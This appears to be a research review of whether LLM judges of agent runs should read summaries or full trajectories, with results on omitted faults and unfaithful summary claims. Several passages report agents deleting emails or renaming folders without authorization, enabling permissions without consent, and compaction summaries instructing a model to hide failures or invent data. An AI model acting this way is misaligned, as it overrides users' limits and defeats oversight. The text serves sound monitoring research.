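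GPT-4o first wrote two summaries of each document without seeing the query, one limited to about 80 tokens and the other to about 120. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B then rated the document from the full text and from each summary, using the same prompt every time. Mohtadi and colleagues compared these ratings with those of professional assessors who had read the full documents. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

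| Judge and input | 2019 collection | 2020 collection | 2024 collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 80-token summary | .583 | .561 | .493 |
| GPT-4o, 120-token summary | .574 | .562 | .497 |
| GPT-4o, full text | .582 | .560 | .493 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 80-token summary | .362 | .245 | .165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 120-token summary | .350 | .313 | .247 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full text | .335 | .277 | .198 |

GPT-4o's agreement with human verdicts was almost the same whether it read summaries or the full text. This is unsurprising for the 2019 collection, where the passages were already about as short as the summaries, and summarizing reduced the judge's total input only from 3.2 million to 3.1 million tokens. The 2024 collection is a better test. Its documents averaged about 363 tokens, so an 80-token summary removed more than three quarters of the text, yet agreement barely changed. But summarizing can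 shorten an agent's record far more, by a factor of 50 in the earlier cost example.

Verdicts can also differ even when kappa is the same. In the 2024 collection, GPT-4o rated 21.1% of the documents irrelevant from the full text and 26.1% from the 80-token summaries, while the human assessors rated 37.3% irrelevant. Summaries made GPT-4o stricter, which brought its overall distribution of ratings closer to the assessors'.

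For agents, the bias could well run the other way. Leaving out the useful part of a document lowers its rating, but a run often fails because of a mistake, and leaving out the mistake makes the run look better. A summary can also cause a wrong fail by leaving out proof that a step worked, but if an agent makes one error among a hundred good steps, the summarizer has far more good steps than errors to report.

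Llama-3.1-8B was much less stable. In the 2020 collection, it rated 30.0% of the documents irrelevant from 80-token summaries and 62.7% from 120-token summaries. On the simpler question of whether a document was relevant at all, its kappa in the 2024 collection fell from .381 with the full text to .101 with the shorter summary. GPT-4o wrote the summaries for both judges, so a summary good enough for one judge may not be good enough for another.

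Mohtadi and colleagues also used the ratings to rank search systems, much as a developer might use verdicts to rank agents. With GPT-4o as the judge, summaries gave rankings close to the human ones overall, but the top of the ranking was less reliable. On one standard measure of search quality, full texts reproduced the leading positions better than summaries in both collections tested, while summaries did better on another measure. A high correlation across all agents therefore gives a developer little assurance about which of two leading agents is better.

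### Giving the judge everything

In *OSWORLD-PRO*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 305 computer tasks. After exploring judge designs extensively, they chose to send the judge the entire trajectory in one request. Runs average 55 steps, and the longest has 149. Each step contains the agent's reasoning, its action, and a screenshot with the click or keystroke drawn on it.

The judge also receives a list of subgoals, about nine per task. For every step, it must identify which subgoal the agent is working on, whether that subgoal is possible, and whether the step makes progress on it and completes it. People did the same for all the runs, and a second person labelled them independently. The table gives agreement on three measures of completion. Step scores are F1 averages, subgoal scores are the share of subgoals with the right final status, and task scores reflect how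 close the judge came to the share of subgoals completed.

| Who labelled the run | Step | Subgoal | Task | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 97.6 | 95.6 | 96.0 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 94.3 | 94.1 | 93.0 | $0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 67.8 | 83.8 | 86.5 | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 93.3 | 91.2 | 89.6 | $0.05 |

At its best, the judge came within about three points of a second human on all three. The average input was about 145,000 tokens, far beyond the 32,000 at which Wang, Hu and colleagues found that judges performed very poorly when comparing pairs of runs. Newer models may handle long inputs better, and the list of subgoals probably helps by specifying what to look for. The large drop without reasoning suggests that fitting the record into the context window isn't enough and that the judge also needs to reason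 through it.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three models tested, judged a whole run for about five cents. A summarizer can't save much money at that price, so it is only worth using if it improves the verdict.

Even when it read everything, the best-performing judge scored 61.9 on whether a subgoal was possible, against 91.6 for the second human, and 74.7 on whether a step made progress, against 94.1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that these questions are more subjective. The judge was also too optimistic, marking 5.1% of steps as aimed at something impossible, while people marked 15.3%.

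A single full-context request could reach 500 megabytes, and only the GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large. Claude, Gemini and open-weight models returned errors about the request size, the number of images or the context window. The main results include no judge that reads summaries, so they show that full-context judging can work on runs of this length, but not that it works better than judging from a good summary.

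Even a complete set of screenshots can lack the evidence needed to judge a run. On 354 runs, Wu and colleagues compared two ways of checking whether an agent had finished its task, using an automatic checker as the reference. One method used only screenshots, while the other could also inspect files, command outputs and the state of applications. The extra evidence raised recall on successful runs from 0.67 to 0.81 with about the same precision. A file that the agent saved may never appear on screen, in which case neither a summary nor the full set of screenshots would show whether it exists.

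*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) seems at first to show that judges miss most problems even in short conversations. It compared the automatic quality check on a Singapore coffee brand's food-ordering chatbot with exhaustive human review. In a batch of 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the check marked none of the conversations as failed. In a smaller batch, it caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. The conversations had only five to nine user turns, so the transcripts can't have been too long for the check to handle.

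But the quality check didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and 113 of those ended up under "brand voice" because the rubric's only other categories were intent and personalization. Zhang and colleagues therefore blame the rubric and the software around the judge more than the judge's ability to notice problems. The number of notes doesn't measure recall, though, since some of them could be false alarms.

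Zhang and colleagues are also unclear about how much of each conversation the judge used. They describe it in one place as scoring the transcript and elsewhere as scoring single turns or the last turn. This matters because some dangers are visible only when turns are read together, as when a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then confirms an order that already contains milk. The study is therefore poor evidence against full-context judging. It does show that a better input won't help if the verdict has no way to record the fault.

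### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies keeps the agent runs, judge and prompt the same and changes only whether the judge reads the record or a summary. Two studies that insert faults into correct runs show how to set up such a test.

Experiments that compare summaries with fuller records should give the judge the same instruction for both. On faults that left the reply unchanged, the paired discrimination of Mohammadi's judge rose from zero to 0.69 when the judge saw every step but was still asked only about the reply. Telling it to check each step raised this to 1.00. Changing the input and the instruction together would have made the whole improvement look like an effect of the longer input, when 0.31 of it came from the new instruction.

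*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) specifies the model, the instruction and the "view" separately for each test condition. The view is the part or version of the trajectory that the judge receives.

In a summarize-then-judge pipeline, the view is the summary. Suppose the summarizer mentions an inserted fault with probability m, and otherwise writes the kind of summary it would write for the clean run. Let h be the chance that the judge flags a run when the summary mentions the fault, and f the chance that it flags a run when the summary doesn't. Then:

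- flag rate on faulty runs: m × h + (1 − m) × f
- flag rate on clean runs: f
- paired discrimination: m × (h − f)

Paired discrimination can't be higher than m, the share of faults the summarizer mentions, however good the judge is. For example, if the summarizer mentions 80% of faults, and the judge flags 95% of the runs with a mentioned fault and 5% of all other runs, paired discrimination is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A full-context judge that flags 85% of faulty runs and 10% of clean ones does slightly better, at 0.75. If longer records reduce the share of faulty runs it flags to 60%, it does much worse, at 0.50, provided that the summarizer doesn't also miss more faults.

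A good experiment would therefore test several lengths. It could take a clean run and a copy with one fault, then pad both with the same harmless steps until they reach, say, 10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 tokens. This is better than just comparing short runs with long ones, because long runs differ in other ways. Xue and colleagues found that three of their agents took nearly twice as many steps on tasks they failed as on tasks they completed. The judge's context window must fit the longest version. The experiment should also include real failures, since inserted faults may be unusually easy to spot. People should label them from the full record, because labels made from summaries would bias the comparison towards summaries.

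The judge would grade every run from the full record and from a summary. It would also help to have it grade a raw excerpt as short as the summary. If verdicts on the excerpt and the summary matched human verdicts equally well, any advantage over the full record would come from the shorter input, not from the summarizer's work. Each run needs several summaries because a model may mention a fault in one and omit it from the next.

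An experiment also needs enough runs to detect a difference between the two inputs. Suppose the judge is right from only one of the inputs on 15% of runs, and one input gives the right verdict 5 percentage points more often than the other. The experiment would need about 470 runs at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. AgentRewardBench has enough public, labelled runs for a first comparison without padding.

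If summaries help because judges handle long inputs poorly, the full-context judge should outperform the summary-based judge on the short versions and lose its lead as the padding grows. If its lead stays the same or widens, the summarizer probably handles the length at least as poorly as the judge does.

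## Which of the agent's errors does the summary leave out?

The chance that a summary mentions a fault, m in the formula for paired discrimination, varies by fault. Almost any summary will mention a crash that ends the run, but a summary may leave out a wrong argument at step 37 of 120 if the call went through.

Measurements of m for summaries written for a judge are hard to find. Most of the numbers below come from summaries of conversations and from compaction summaries, which an agent writes of its own history so that it can continue working with less context. They show what models tend to leave out when they aren't prompted to report the agent's faults. A summarizer prompted to report them would probably do better.

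### Why some faults disappear

*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that, for four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, summary length barely depended on the length of the input or on the prompt. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lengthened the input from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the summaries came out at 0.84 to 1.28 times their earlier length. A summary of about the same length therefore has to cover ten times as many lines, and an error may take up only one of them.

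Wang and colleagues tracked instructions that limit how an agent may work, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". In sessions of tool use, summaries kept up to about 90% of these instructions when the input was 10,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b kept 36% with the better of two prompts, and the average over all summarizers and datasets was 17%. The loss may be smaller in ordinary use, because two of the three datasets join separate sessions into one long input, so an instruction from the first session can look out of date. But they also tested coding runs of about 100,000 tokens with 126 instructions that were already in real GitHub issues, and no summarizer kept more than 28.6%.

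Summaries leave out material even when the transcript is short. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan et al., 2026), annotators checked summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries and was told to include all necessary details. Of these summaries, 29.7% skipped at least one whole turn and 73.4% missed some detail, although few useful summaries could meet the second standard.

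The skipped turns came mostly from the middle of the conversation. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, instructions near the end usually survived best and those at the start worst. The two results differ on the worst position, but both suggest that late material is more likely to survive. A judge who reads only the summary may therefore miss an agent's decisive mistake, which can happen long before its last steps.

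A fault is also easy to miss when the step looks like ordinary work. In one of Mohammadi's support-desk conditions, the judge saw every step of a refund case but was told to judge only the reply. In 50 runs, the agent requested the refund policy for a product that didn't exist, and the tool returned an error. The judge flagged 32 of them. In another 50, the agent looked up the order a second time when it should have read the policy, and the call succeeded. The judge flagged only 6 of those. The same model flagged all 100 runs when told to check each step. A summarizer told only to describe the run could easily make the same mistake and write that the agent "looked up the order and policy details".

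Newer models also miss deviations that produce no error. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, changed documented behaviour in software projects while keeping every existing test passing. One change replaced an exact-match score with a looser comparison of meaning. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, had to find the changes by reading the code, and they scored from 0.165 to 0.510 out of 1 for identifying the right locations. The test used code rather than trajectories, but a summarizer that misses similar deviations in a trajectory will leave them out of its summary.

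Summaries also tend to omit exact values, and when an agent calls a tool with a wrong argument, the error is often in such a value. *MemTrace* examined Mem0, a system that condenses conversations into stored facts, and found that it tended to keep the general description of an event but drop the date. It also discarded whole lists of exact quantities. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) gives the example of a summary that mentions that Joanna recommended a fantasy series to Nate but omits the title. Similarly, the summary "booked the flight to Oslo" would be true even if the agent had booked the wrong day.

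A summary can leave out an error that the agent's later steps have hidden. Suppose an agent deletes a folder of customer uploads to free disk space, then creates an empty folder with the same name because the program needs one. From a summary of the final state, a reader would learn that the folder exists and the program runs, but not that the agent deleted the uploads. Compaction prompts encourage this kind of summary because they focus mainly on objectives, the current state and next steps. A summary that reports that all checks passed can also be accurate and still leave out an error. Sun, Yan and colleagues describe a case, adapted from a real problem, in which checks of an outside service passed because the program reused stored responses and never contacted the service.

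Goal-focused prompts, such as those Sun and colleagues wrote for DigiData, make summaries leave out side effects by design. People supervising phone agents on the DigiData benchmark had to stop the agent for an unsafe action in about 0.5% of runs, and most of these actions enabled permissions without the user's consent. If the goal was to find a recipe, the summary would leave out a permission to read the user's contacts because it is unrelated to that goal.

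### When the summary loses the rule

Many actions are faults only because of something the user said, so a summary can report an action accurately and still leave out what made it a fault. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it. The agent then received a scripted request to continue, which did not authorize any deletion.

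The agent deleted nothing before the summary in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary. One summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. A judge that knew the task only from this summary would count the agent's ten unauthorized deletions as good work.

The newest models lose rules too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on tasks that require an agent to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The opening message states three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. If every summary had dropped a third of the remaining rules, under 2% would have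 survived ten rounds, instead of about a third. The first summary therefore seems to cause much of the loss, and a rule that appears in one summary is usually copied into the next.

In real coding sessions, the summaries also dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. A judge needs those instructions to recognize overreach. DigiData, NNetNav and WebJudge all give the judge the task separately, so the judge sees any rule in the original request, but a summary can still drop a rule that the user adds in the middle of a conversation.

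### What an omission does to the verdict

When a summary leaves out a fault, the judge is in much the same position as Mohammadi's judge that saw only the reply, although that study withheld the evidence instead of summarizing it.

Mohammadi wrote a fixed script that always handles a refund case correctly. A program then changed one call in a correct run and replayed the rest, so the tools' responses fit the changed run. This gave 400 runs with exact labels: 100 clean ones and 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Four kinds leave the final reply unchanged:

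- fetching the order again in place of the policy
- requesting the policy for an invented product
- paying a refund without the eligibility check
- refunding an amount that the check didn't authorize

The reply-only judge flagged 76% of the runs with unauthorized refund amounts, but its paired discrimination for that fault was zero. It tended to flag refund cases even when the agent had made no error. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, and none of 50 clean runs in three scenarios where the agent correctly passed the case to a person. Because unauthorized refund amounts occur only in refund cases, a test on faulty runs alone would suggest that the judge detects them fairly well.

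That recall was also unstable. It had ranged from 34% to 76% across the four kinds of fault, but when Mohammadi reran the prompt on newer software for running the same model, it fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero.

Unlike a bare reply, a summary omits a fault only some of the time, and its wording varies even between nearly identical runs. The judge may therefore flag one summary and pass another by chance, but these differences average out over many runs and don't enable the judge to detect an omitted fault.

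When a summary leaves something out, models don't seem to reliably notice and refuse to pass the run. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), models answered questions from short messages that other models had written. In one task, two models made 17 errors after a discussion. A necessary fact was missing each time, and the same models answered all 17 cases correctly when they had the complete facts. In other tests, the smaller model made 18 errors because it never received the query, and in 17 of them it expressed complete certainty by giving a probability of 0 or 1.

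### How many faults have to survive?

As before, paired discrimination is m × (h − f), where h is the judge's flag rate when the summary mentions the fault and f is its flag rate on clean runs. Suppose m is 0.6, h is 0.9 and f is 0.1. The judge then flags 58% of faulty runs, including 4% whose summaries show no sign of the fault, and paired discrimination is 0.48.

If a full-context judge does poorly on a long record, flagging 55% of faulty runs and 10% of clean ones, its paired discrimination is 0.45, and the summary judge does better. The break-even value of m is the full-context judge's paired discrimination divided by h − f, or 0.45 / 0.8 = 0.5625 here. The table shows how quickly this threshold rises as the full-context judge improves, if both judges flag 10% of clean runs.

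| Faulty runs the full-context judge flags | Its paired discrimination | Share of faults the summary must mention to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.45 | 56.25% |
| 70% | 0.60 | 75% |
| 85% | 0.75 | 93.75% |
| 95% | 0.85 | Impossible |

The last row is impossible because paired discrimination would be only 0.8 even if the summary mentioned every fault. A pipeline that made sense with a weak judge can therefore become a handicap when the model is upgraded, unless the new model also raises m or h.

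A judge's advantage can also be small in practice. If 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty, the summary-based judge in the first example catches 29 of them and the full-context judge catches 27 or 28. Each also raises about 95 false alarms.

The calculation assumes that a summary that omits the fault looks no more suspicious than a summary of a clean run. It also treats h as fixed, although the faults that the summary keeps are probably the obvious ones, which a full-context judge would likely catch too. A comparison of the two judges should therefore use the same faults for both.

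A real failure may leave several signs in the transcript. If there are three, and each independently has a 60% chance of appearing in the summary, at least one will appear about 94% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a summarizer that misunderstands one step may leave out everything that followed from it.

### How can a summary help if it adds no information?

An ideal judge that has the trajectory gains nothing from a summary made only from it, since the judge could write the same summary itself. This follows from the data-processing inequality in information theory, which states that processing a record can't increase the information it carries about a question.

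The argument doesn't apply if the summarizer has information from elsewhere, such as the company's refund policy or the files that the agent saved. It also concerns the best possible judge, and a real judge can fail to use much of a long input.

Sun, Yan and colleagues provide evidence of that second limit. They asked models to review 100 real coding sessions and find decisions that the user should have had a chance to check, then scored the answers against the user's later complaint. On the shortest third of the sessions, three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence 66.7% of the time on average. On the longest third, which were typically about 86,000 tokens long, the average fell to 42.2%.

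The team then used fixed rules to organize the same messages and tool results by task. No model rewrote anything and the rules added no information, yet the figure for the longest sessions rose to 53.0%. Each group had only about 33 sessions, and long sessions may also be harder for other reasons. Still, the improvement on the same sessions suggests that the models had failed to use evidence they already had. Organizing the full record by task may therefore provide some of the benefit people hope to get from a summary, without leaving anything out.

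Actual summarizing can help a weak model. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), small models answered questions about recorded agent sessions, and one with 1.2 billion parameters did better with a compacted history than with the full one. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the paper claims only that compaction beat simple truncation. The developer was testing its own product, but the pattern makes sense because a model that reads long inputs well has less to gain from a shorter one.

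### Why can a summary seem complete and still hide the faults?

A completeness score averages over everything in a run or a dataset, and most of that is uneventful. For example, people stopped unsafe phone actions in about 0.5% of runs, so a summarizer could omit every one of those actions and still write complete summaries for about 99.5% of runs. Similarly, the 98% completeness rating for Anthropic's monitoring summaries doesn't measure how often the summaries include a rare kind of fault.

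Salle and colleagues found the same split. For the two models with the largest context windows that regularly needed compaction, task scores barely changed when summaries replaced the history more often, even though the summaries were losing rules. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), information that a compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps. But these agents could reread their own files and recover most of what they needed for the task. A judge that receives only text cannot do this, so a good task score is weak evidence that the same summary would support a correct verdict.

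An average over faults can also mislead. Suppose half of an agent's faults are crashes, which the summary mentions 95% of the time, and half are calls with wrong arguments, which it mentions 25% of the time. The average is 60%, as in the example above, and paired discrimination is again 0.48 overall, but it is 0.76 for crashes and only 0.20 for wrong arguments. If a new version of the agent crashes less often and passes wrong arguments more often, the judge will become less reliable even though neither the judge nor the summarizer has changed.

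Automatic checks for omissions may also miss an agent's unusual faults. In *OmitEHR*, Lin and Welch (2026) note that omissions are now the most common failure that evaluations find in model-written summaries of patient records. Their detector learns which sentences clinicians included in past summaries, then looks for similar sentences that a new summary leaves out. It predicted clinicians' choices better than a prompted model did. A detector like this should work well for information that people usually include, but an agent's unusual fault may not resemble anything in the earlier summaries.

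Random samples don't solve the problem either. If 0.5% of runs contain a certain fault, a sample of 1,000 will include about five examples of it. Even if the summaries mention all five, the true survival rate could be as low as 48% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). Inserting the same kind of fault into 50 clean runs, as Mohammadi did, gives a much better estimate of m for that fault.

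But inserted faults don't show which faults are common. When Mohammadi let a model run the refund desk itself, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs out of 60. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, a fault that changes the reply. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these runs, but also 18 of the 47 that the checker passed. A judge that checked each step flagged only 6 of the faulty runs and 4 of those that passed. The checker couldn't detect two of the six kinds of fault, so the runs may have contained other kinds too. A developer needs inserted faults to estimate how often each kind survives, and labelled real runs to find out how much each kind matters.

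## How often does the summary state things that did not happen?

A summary can mention every important step of a run and still mislead the judge by describing one of them wrongly. The confirmation number in the two-orders example is invented, but many unfaithful statements change a detail of something real. Unfaithful statements are common in summaries of conversations, though many are harmless. They are rarer in the factual parts of agents' own compaction summaries, but some of those would reverse a verdict. None of the rates below comes from a summary written for a judge.

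### Kinds of unfaithful statement

Most of the categories come from research on dialogue summaries. They fit agent runs fairly well because a run is also a sequence of turns by several parties. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of error | What the trajectory contains | What the summary states |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The refund tool returned "amount: 48.00" | The agent refunded $84 |
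| Wrong party | The customer cancelled her subscription herself | The agent cancelled the subscription |
| Attempt reported as a result | The agent called the email tool, which timed out | The agent emailed a receipt |
| Wrong order | The agent paid the refund, then checked whether the order was eligible | The agent checked eligibility, then paid the refund |
| Added inference | The address lookup returned no match | The customer had given a wrong address |
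| Invented event | No tool returned a confirmation number | The agent received confirmation number 40917 |

Ramnath and colleagues have a category for most of these errors. Their example of a changed meaning is a summary that turns a request for a steak and mushroom recipe into one for steak and tofu. They also count "wrong linking", where the summary connects true details incorrectly, such as by swapping the amounts of two refunds.

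*Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) has a category for wrong conclusions about events that the dialogue leaves unconfirmed, which is the closest match to reporting an attempt as a result. *A Survey on Dialogue Summarization* (2021) also lists errors of tense and modality, which would presumably include changing "I will email her" to "the agent emailed her".

Added inferences are the kind of error most typical of language models. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, call them circumstantial inferences, meaning statements that are plausible in context but that nobody made. In one example, Cameron calls Peyton "honey" and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. These inferences made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, the two language models they tested, but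 only 1% for BART, an older and smaller model. Such a guess is riskier in a summary for a judge than in a summary of a family chat. If an agent presses "submit" and lands on the home page, for example, the summarizer may infer that the form went through.

Agents make similar errors in their own messages. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, distinguishes invented parameter values, actions that don't appear in the log, and state that doesn't exist, such as a file the agent never created. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) has a category for steps that an agent skips, reorders or fabricates. Both papers describe what agents write, but their definitions refer to tool logs and so would be easy to adapt to summaries.

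### Rates in summaries of conversations

Ramnath and colleagues examined 192 summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and found that 70.3% contained at least one unfaithful statement. Two years earlier, Ferracane and colleagues found that about 23% of GPT-4's summaries did.

The newer model was not necessarily worse. Ramnath and colleagues' strict scheme counts as an error any explanation the summarizer adds, even a guess that someone asked for a recipe because they were hungry. They also asked for detailed summaries, which create more chances for error. About 24% of their summaries put turns in the wrong order or credited words to the wrong speaker, and 62% had an error in the content of a turn.

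Each kind of error usually affected a single sentence. Invented speech and added explanations came mostly at the end, where the summarizer tended to add a comment of its own. In a summary of an agent's run, the end is also where the judge would look for the outcome.

Neither rate is much help in estimating how often a verdict would change. Anthropic's audit of its monitoring summaries is closer to practical use, but the 96% it rated at least "Mostly" accurate could include summaries with minor errors.

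### A wrong payment in a compaction summary

Two newer studies compare agents' compaction summaries with what the tools returned. These summaries contain plans, which a judge has little use for.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) studied summaries made with the prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. GPT-5.6 Luna acted as both agent and summarizer, with three runs on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps. Of the 44 runs that failed, Min and Chen excluded 9 on tasks whose reference solution compared song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes.

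For each of the other 35, language model annotators traced the failure back to the action that caused it. They then checked whether that action carried out an entry in the summary, and whether the tool outputs before the summary supported that entry.

| What the failing action followed | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| A summary entry that no tool output supported | 22 |
| A summary entry that a tool output contradicted | 3 |
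| A summary entry that the tool outputs supported | 4 |
| No summary entry | 6 |

Two independent rounds of annotation agreed in all 44 runs on whether the action followed an entry, and in 40 on support (kappa 0.86). The annotators were models, so this agreement shows that the labels are consistent, but not necessarily correct. The failures also cluster, with nine of the 35 coming from variants of one task. If we count each pattern of failure once per group of similar tasks, 15 of 19 followed an entry.

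In one task, the agent had to work out how much money the user had sent to roommates. The summary listed "Jennifer Powell: $531.00", which differed from the transactions the app had returned, and the agent used that figure in its total. The answer agreed with the summary, so a judge that read the summary would probably pass the run.

More often, in 15 runs, the summary changed the instruction. For example, one user wanted to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a plan to send the friend the whole list, and the agent sent every title in the note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. A judge that learned the task only from this summary would pass that run too.

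The counts don't prove that the entries caused the failures. Summaries contained about four unsupported plans or decisions on average, yet most runs succeeded. The best evidence that an entry caused failures comes from a test task in which the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log records each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed one answer, but the summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out. The agent failed in two of three runs with that entry and succeeded in all three after Min and Chen removed it.

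In 667 summaries, 17.9% of the entries had no source in a tool output or an earlier summary. The share was 86.1% for pending user requests and 67.7% for open tasks, but only 3.4% for exact identifiers such as dates, file paths and ID numbers. An entry without a source isn't necessarily wrong. In a sample of 298 plans and decisions, 24 were incorrect, and entries without a source were correct about as often as the rest (90.6% against 92.2%).

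The 3.4% is the most relevant figure for a judge because it concerns facts, not plans. But wrong values could be more common than that. An entry passed if it contained any information from a tool output or an earlier summary, so one with the right name and the wrong amount could pass. A value invented in one summary could also count as supported in the next. OpenClaw's software also adds some missing identifiers automatically, so the model didn't write all of them.

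### Invented permissions and rules

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for false statements about what an agent may do. In simulated office tasks, a ledger specified which actions the agent could take freely and which needed approval. The agent worked for a while, then wrote a handoff summary, and a fresh copy of the model continued from it. An unsupported authorization is a statement that an action has approval when the ledger and event log show that it doesn't. An unsupported restriction is a stated requirement that the task doesn't contain.

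| Model | Readable summaries | With an unsupported restriction | With an unsupported authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

In one case, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval. The summary stated that he had approved it provided a maintenance window was open. Chu let the model continue from this summary four times, and it renamed the folder twice. When neutral filler replaced the false sentence, the model didn't rename the folder in any of four runs.

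The percentages are lower bounds if the two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were right about the cases they confirmed, because they read only the summaries that a rule-based program had flagged as suspicious. Nobody knows how many errors the program missed. If 2% of the 1,021 gpt-oss-20b summaries without a restriction flag contained an unsupported restriction, the rate for that model would be 4.2% instead of 2.4%.

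The two models' judgments are also uncertain. Chu labelled 60 items by hand, and the labels showed limited agreement with the models' (kappa 0.38). Chu confirmed 6 of the 7 items that the models had confirmed, but also 12 that they hadn't, so the models may have been too strict. The sample included only nine summaries that the program hadn't flagged, far too few to estimate how many it missed. The percentages count only errors about permission, so they exclude others such as wrong amounts or wrong order.

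Larger models didn't reliably avoid the problem. On the same tasks, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters included unsupported restrictions in 1.3% of its summaries and unsupported authorizations in 0.2%. For an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, the rates were 1.7% and 0.9%. Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, included unsupported restrictions in 0.3% of its summaries and no unsupported authorizations. Chu didn't test any of the leading proprietary models.

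The agent's instructions originally included the sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one stating that only the rules or the user's request could require approval, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on held-out tasks. A vague instruction to a judge's summarizer, such as "note any policy violations", might similarly lead it to report violations that did not happen.

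Summaries can also contain instructions for the model to hide failures or make up missing data, which are worse than mistakes. Chu cites an OpenAI report on such instructions in some compaction summaries from reinforcement learning. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of the summaries from one model and 0.27% from another.

These rates may not apply to a judge's summarizer, which has a different prompt and no work of its own to continue. But it has to do some of the same things, such as copying values, keeping track of who approved what, and distinguishing a request from its result. The timing in Chu's main test is also fairly close to that of judging, because most agents wrote the summary when they were about to finish.

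The study also shows that models can act on false summaries. In two sets of runs that started from summaries with unsupported authorizations, models took unauthorized actions in 24 of 120 runs. They took none when given the full history instead. Chu combined the two sets after seeing the results, so the exact difference is uncertain, but a judge that receives the same false approval has no better way to recognize it than the models did.

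### What an unfaithful statement does to the verdict

An invented success can lead the judge to pass an agent that should fail. For example, the judge will accept the renaming if the summary states that Mehta's approval still holds. An invented fault leads the judge to flag acceptable behavior, as when an agent publishes a document it was free to publish and the summary adds that this needed approval. Unless the summary contradicts itself, the judge needs material from the original transcript to catch either error.

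When faults are rare, invented faults can change many more verdicts than invented successes, because they can affect any clean run, while invented successes only affect faulty ones. In the earlier example with 50 faulty runs out of 1,000, the summaries mentioned 60% of the faults, and the judge caught 29 of the faulty runs with 95 false alarms. Suppose that 5% of all summaries also contain an invented fault, and that the judge treats it like a real one. False alarms then rise from 95 to 133. The judge catches about one more faulty run, for the wrong reason, and its precision on faults falls from 23% to 18%.

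Suppose instead that the summarizer turns a tenth of the faults it would have mentioned into successes. The share of faults it mentions falls from 60% to 54%, and the judge passes two or three more faulty runs. The change is much smaller, but these errors are harder to discover because nobody has a particular reason to open a run that passed.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

The usual way to check a summary is to split it into claims and compare each one with the part of the trajectory it describes. The summarizer can cite a step number for every claim, or a search can find the relevant steps afterwards. A model or a person then decides whether those steps support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The table applies this check to the two-orders summary that contained an invented number.

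| Claim | Evidence in the trajectory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cancelled order 1182 | Step 22 returned "error: order locked" | Contradicted |
| The agent received confirmation number 40917 | None | No support |
| The agent told the customer that 1182 was cancelled | The final message | Supported |

If the checker accepted the agent's final message as proof of the cancellation, the first claim would appear to have support. Min and Chen therefore count tool outputs as evidence, but not the agent's own reasoning.

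Their checker uses a keyword search to find passages for each entry, then sends all the entries and passages to Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text. Measured against the annotators' labels, the checker had an AUROC of 0.905 for whether an entry had a source, which means it ranked a random entry with a source above a random entry without one about 90% of the time (chance is 50%). It cost under $0.002 per task, although the histories were short.

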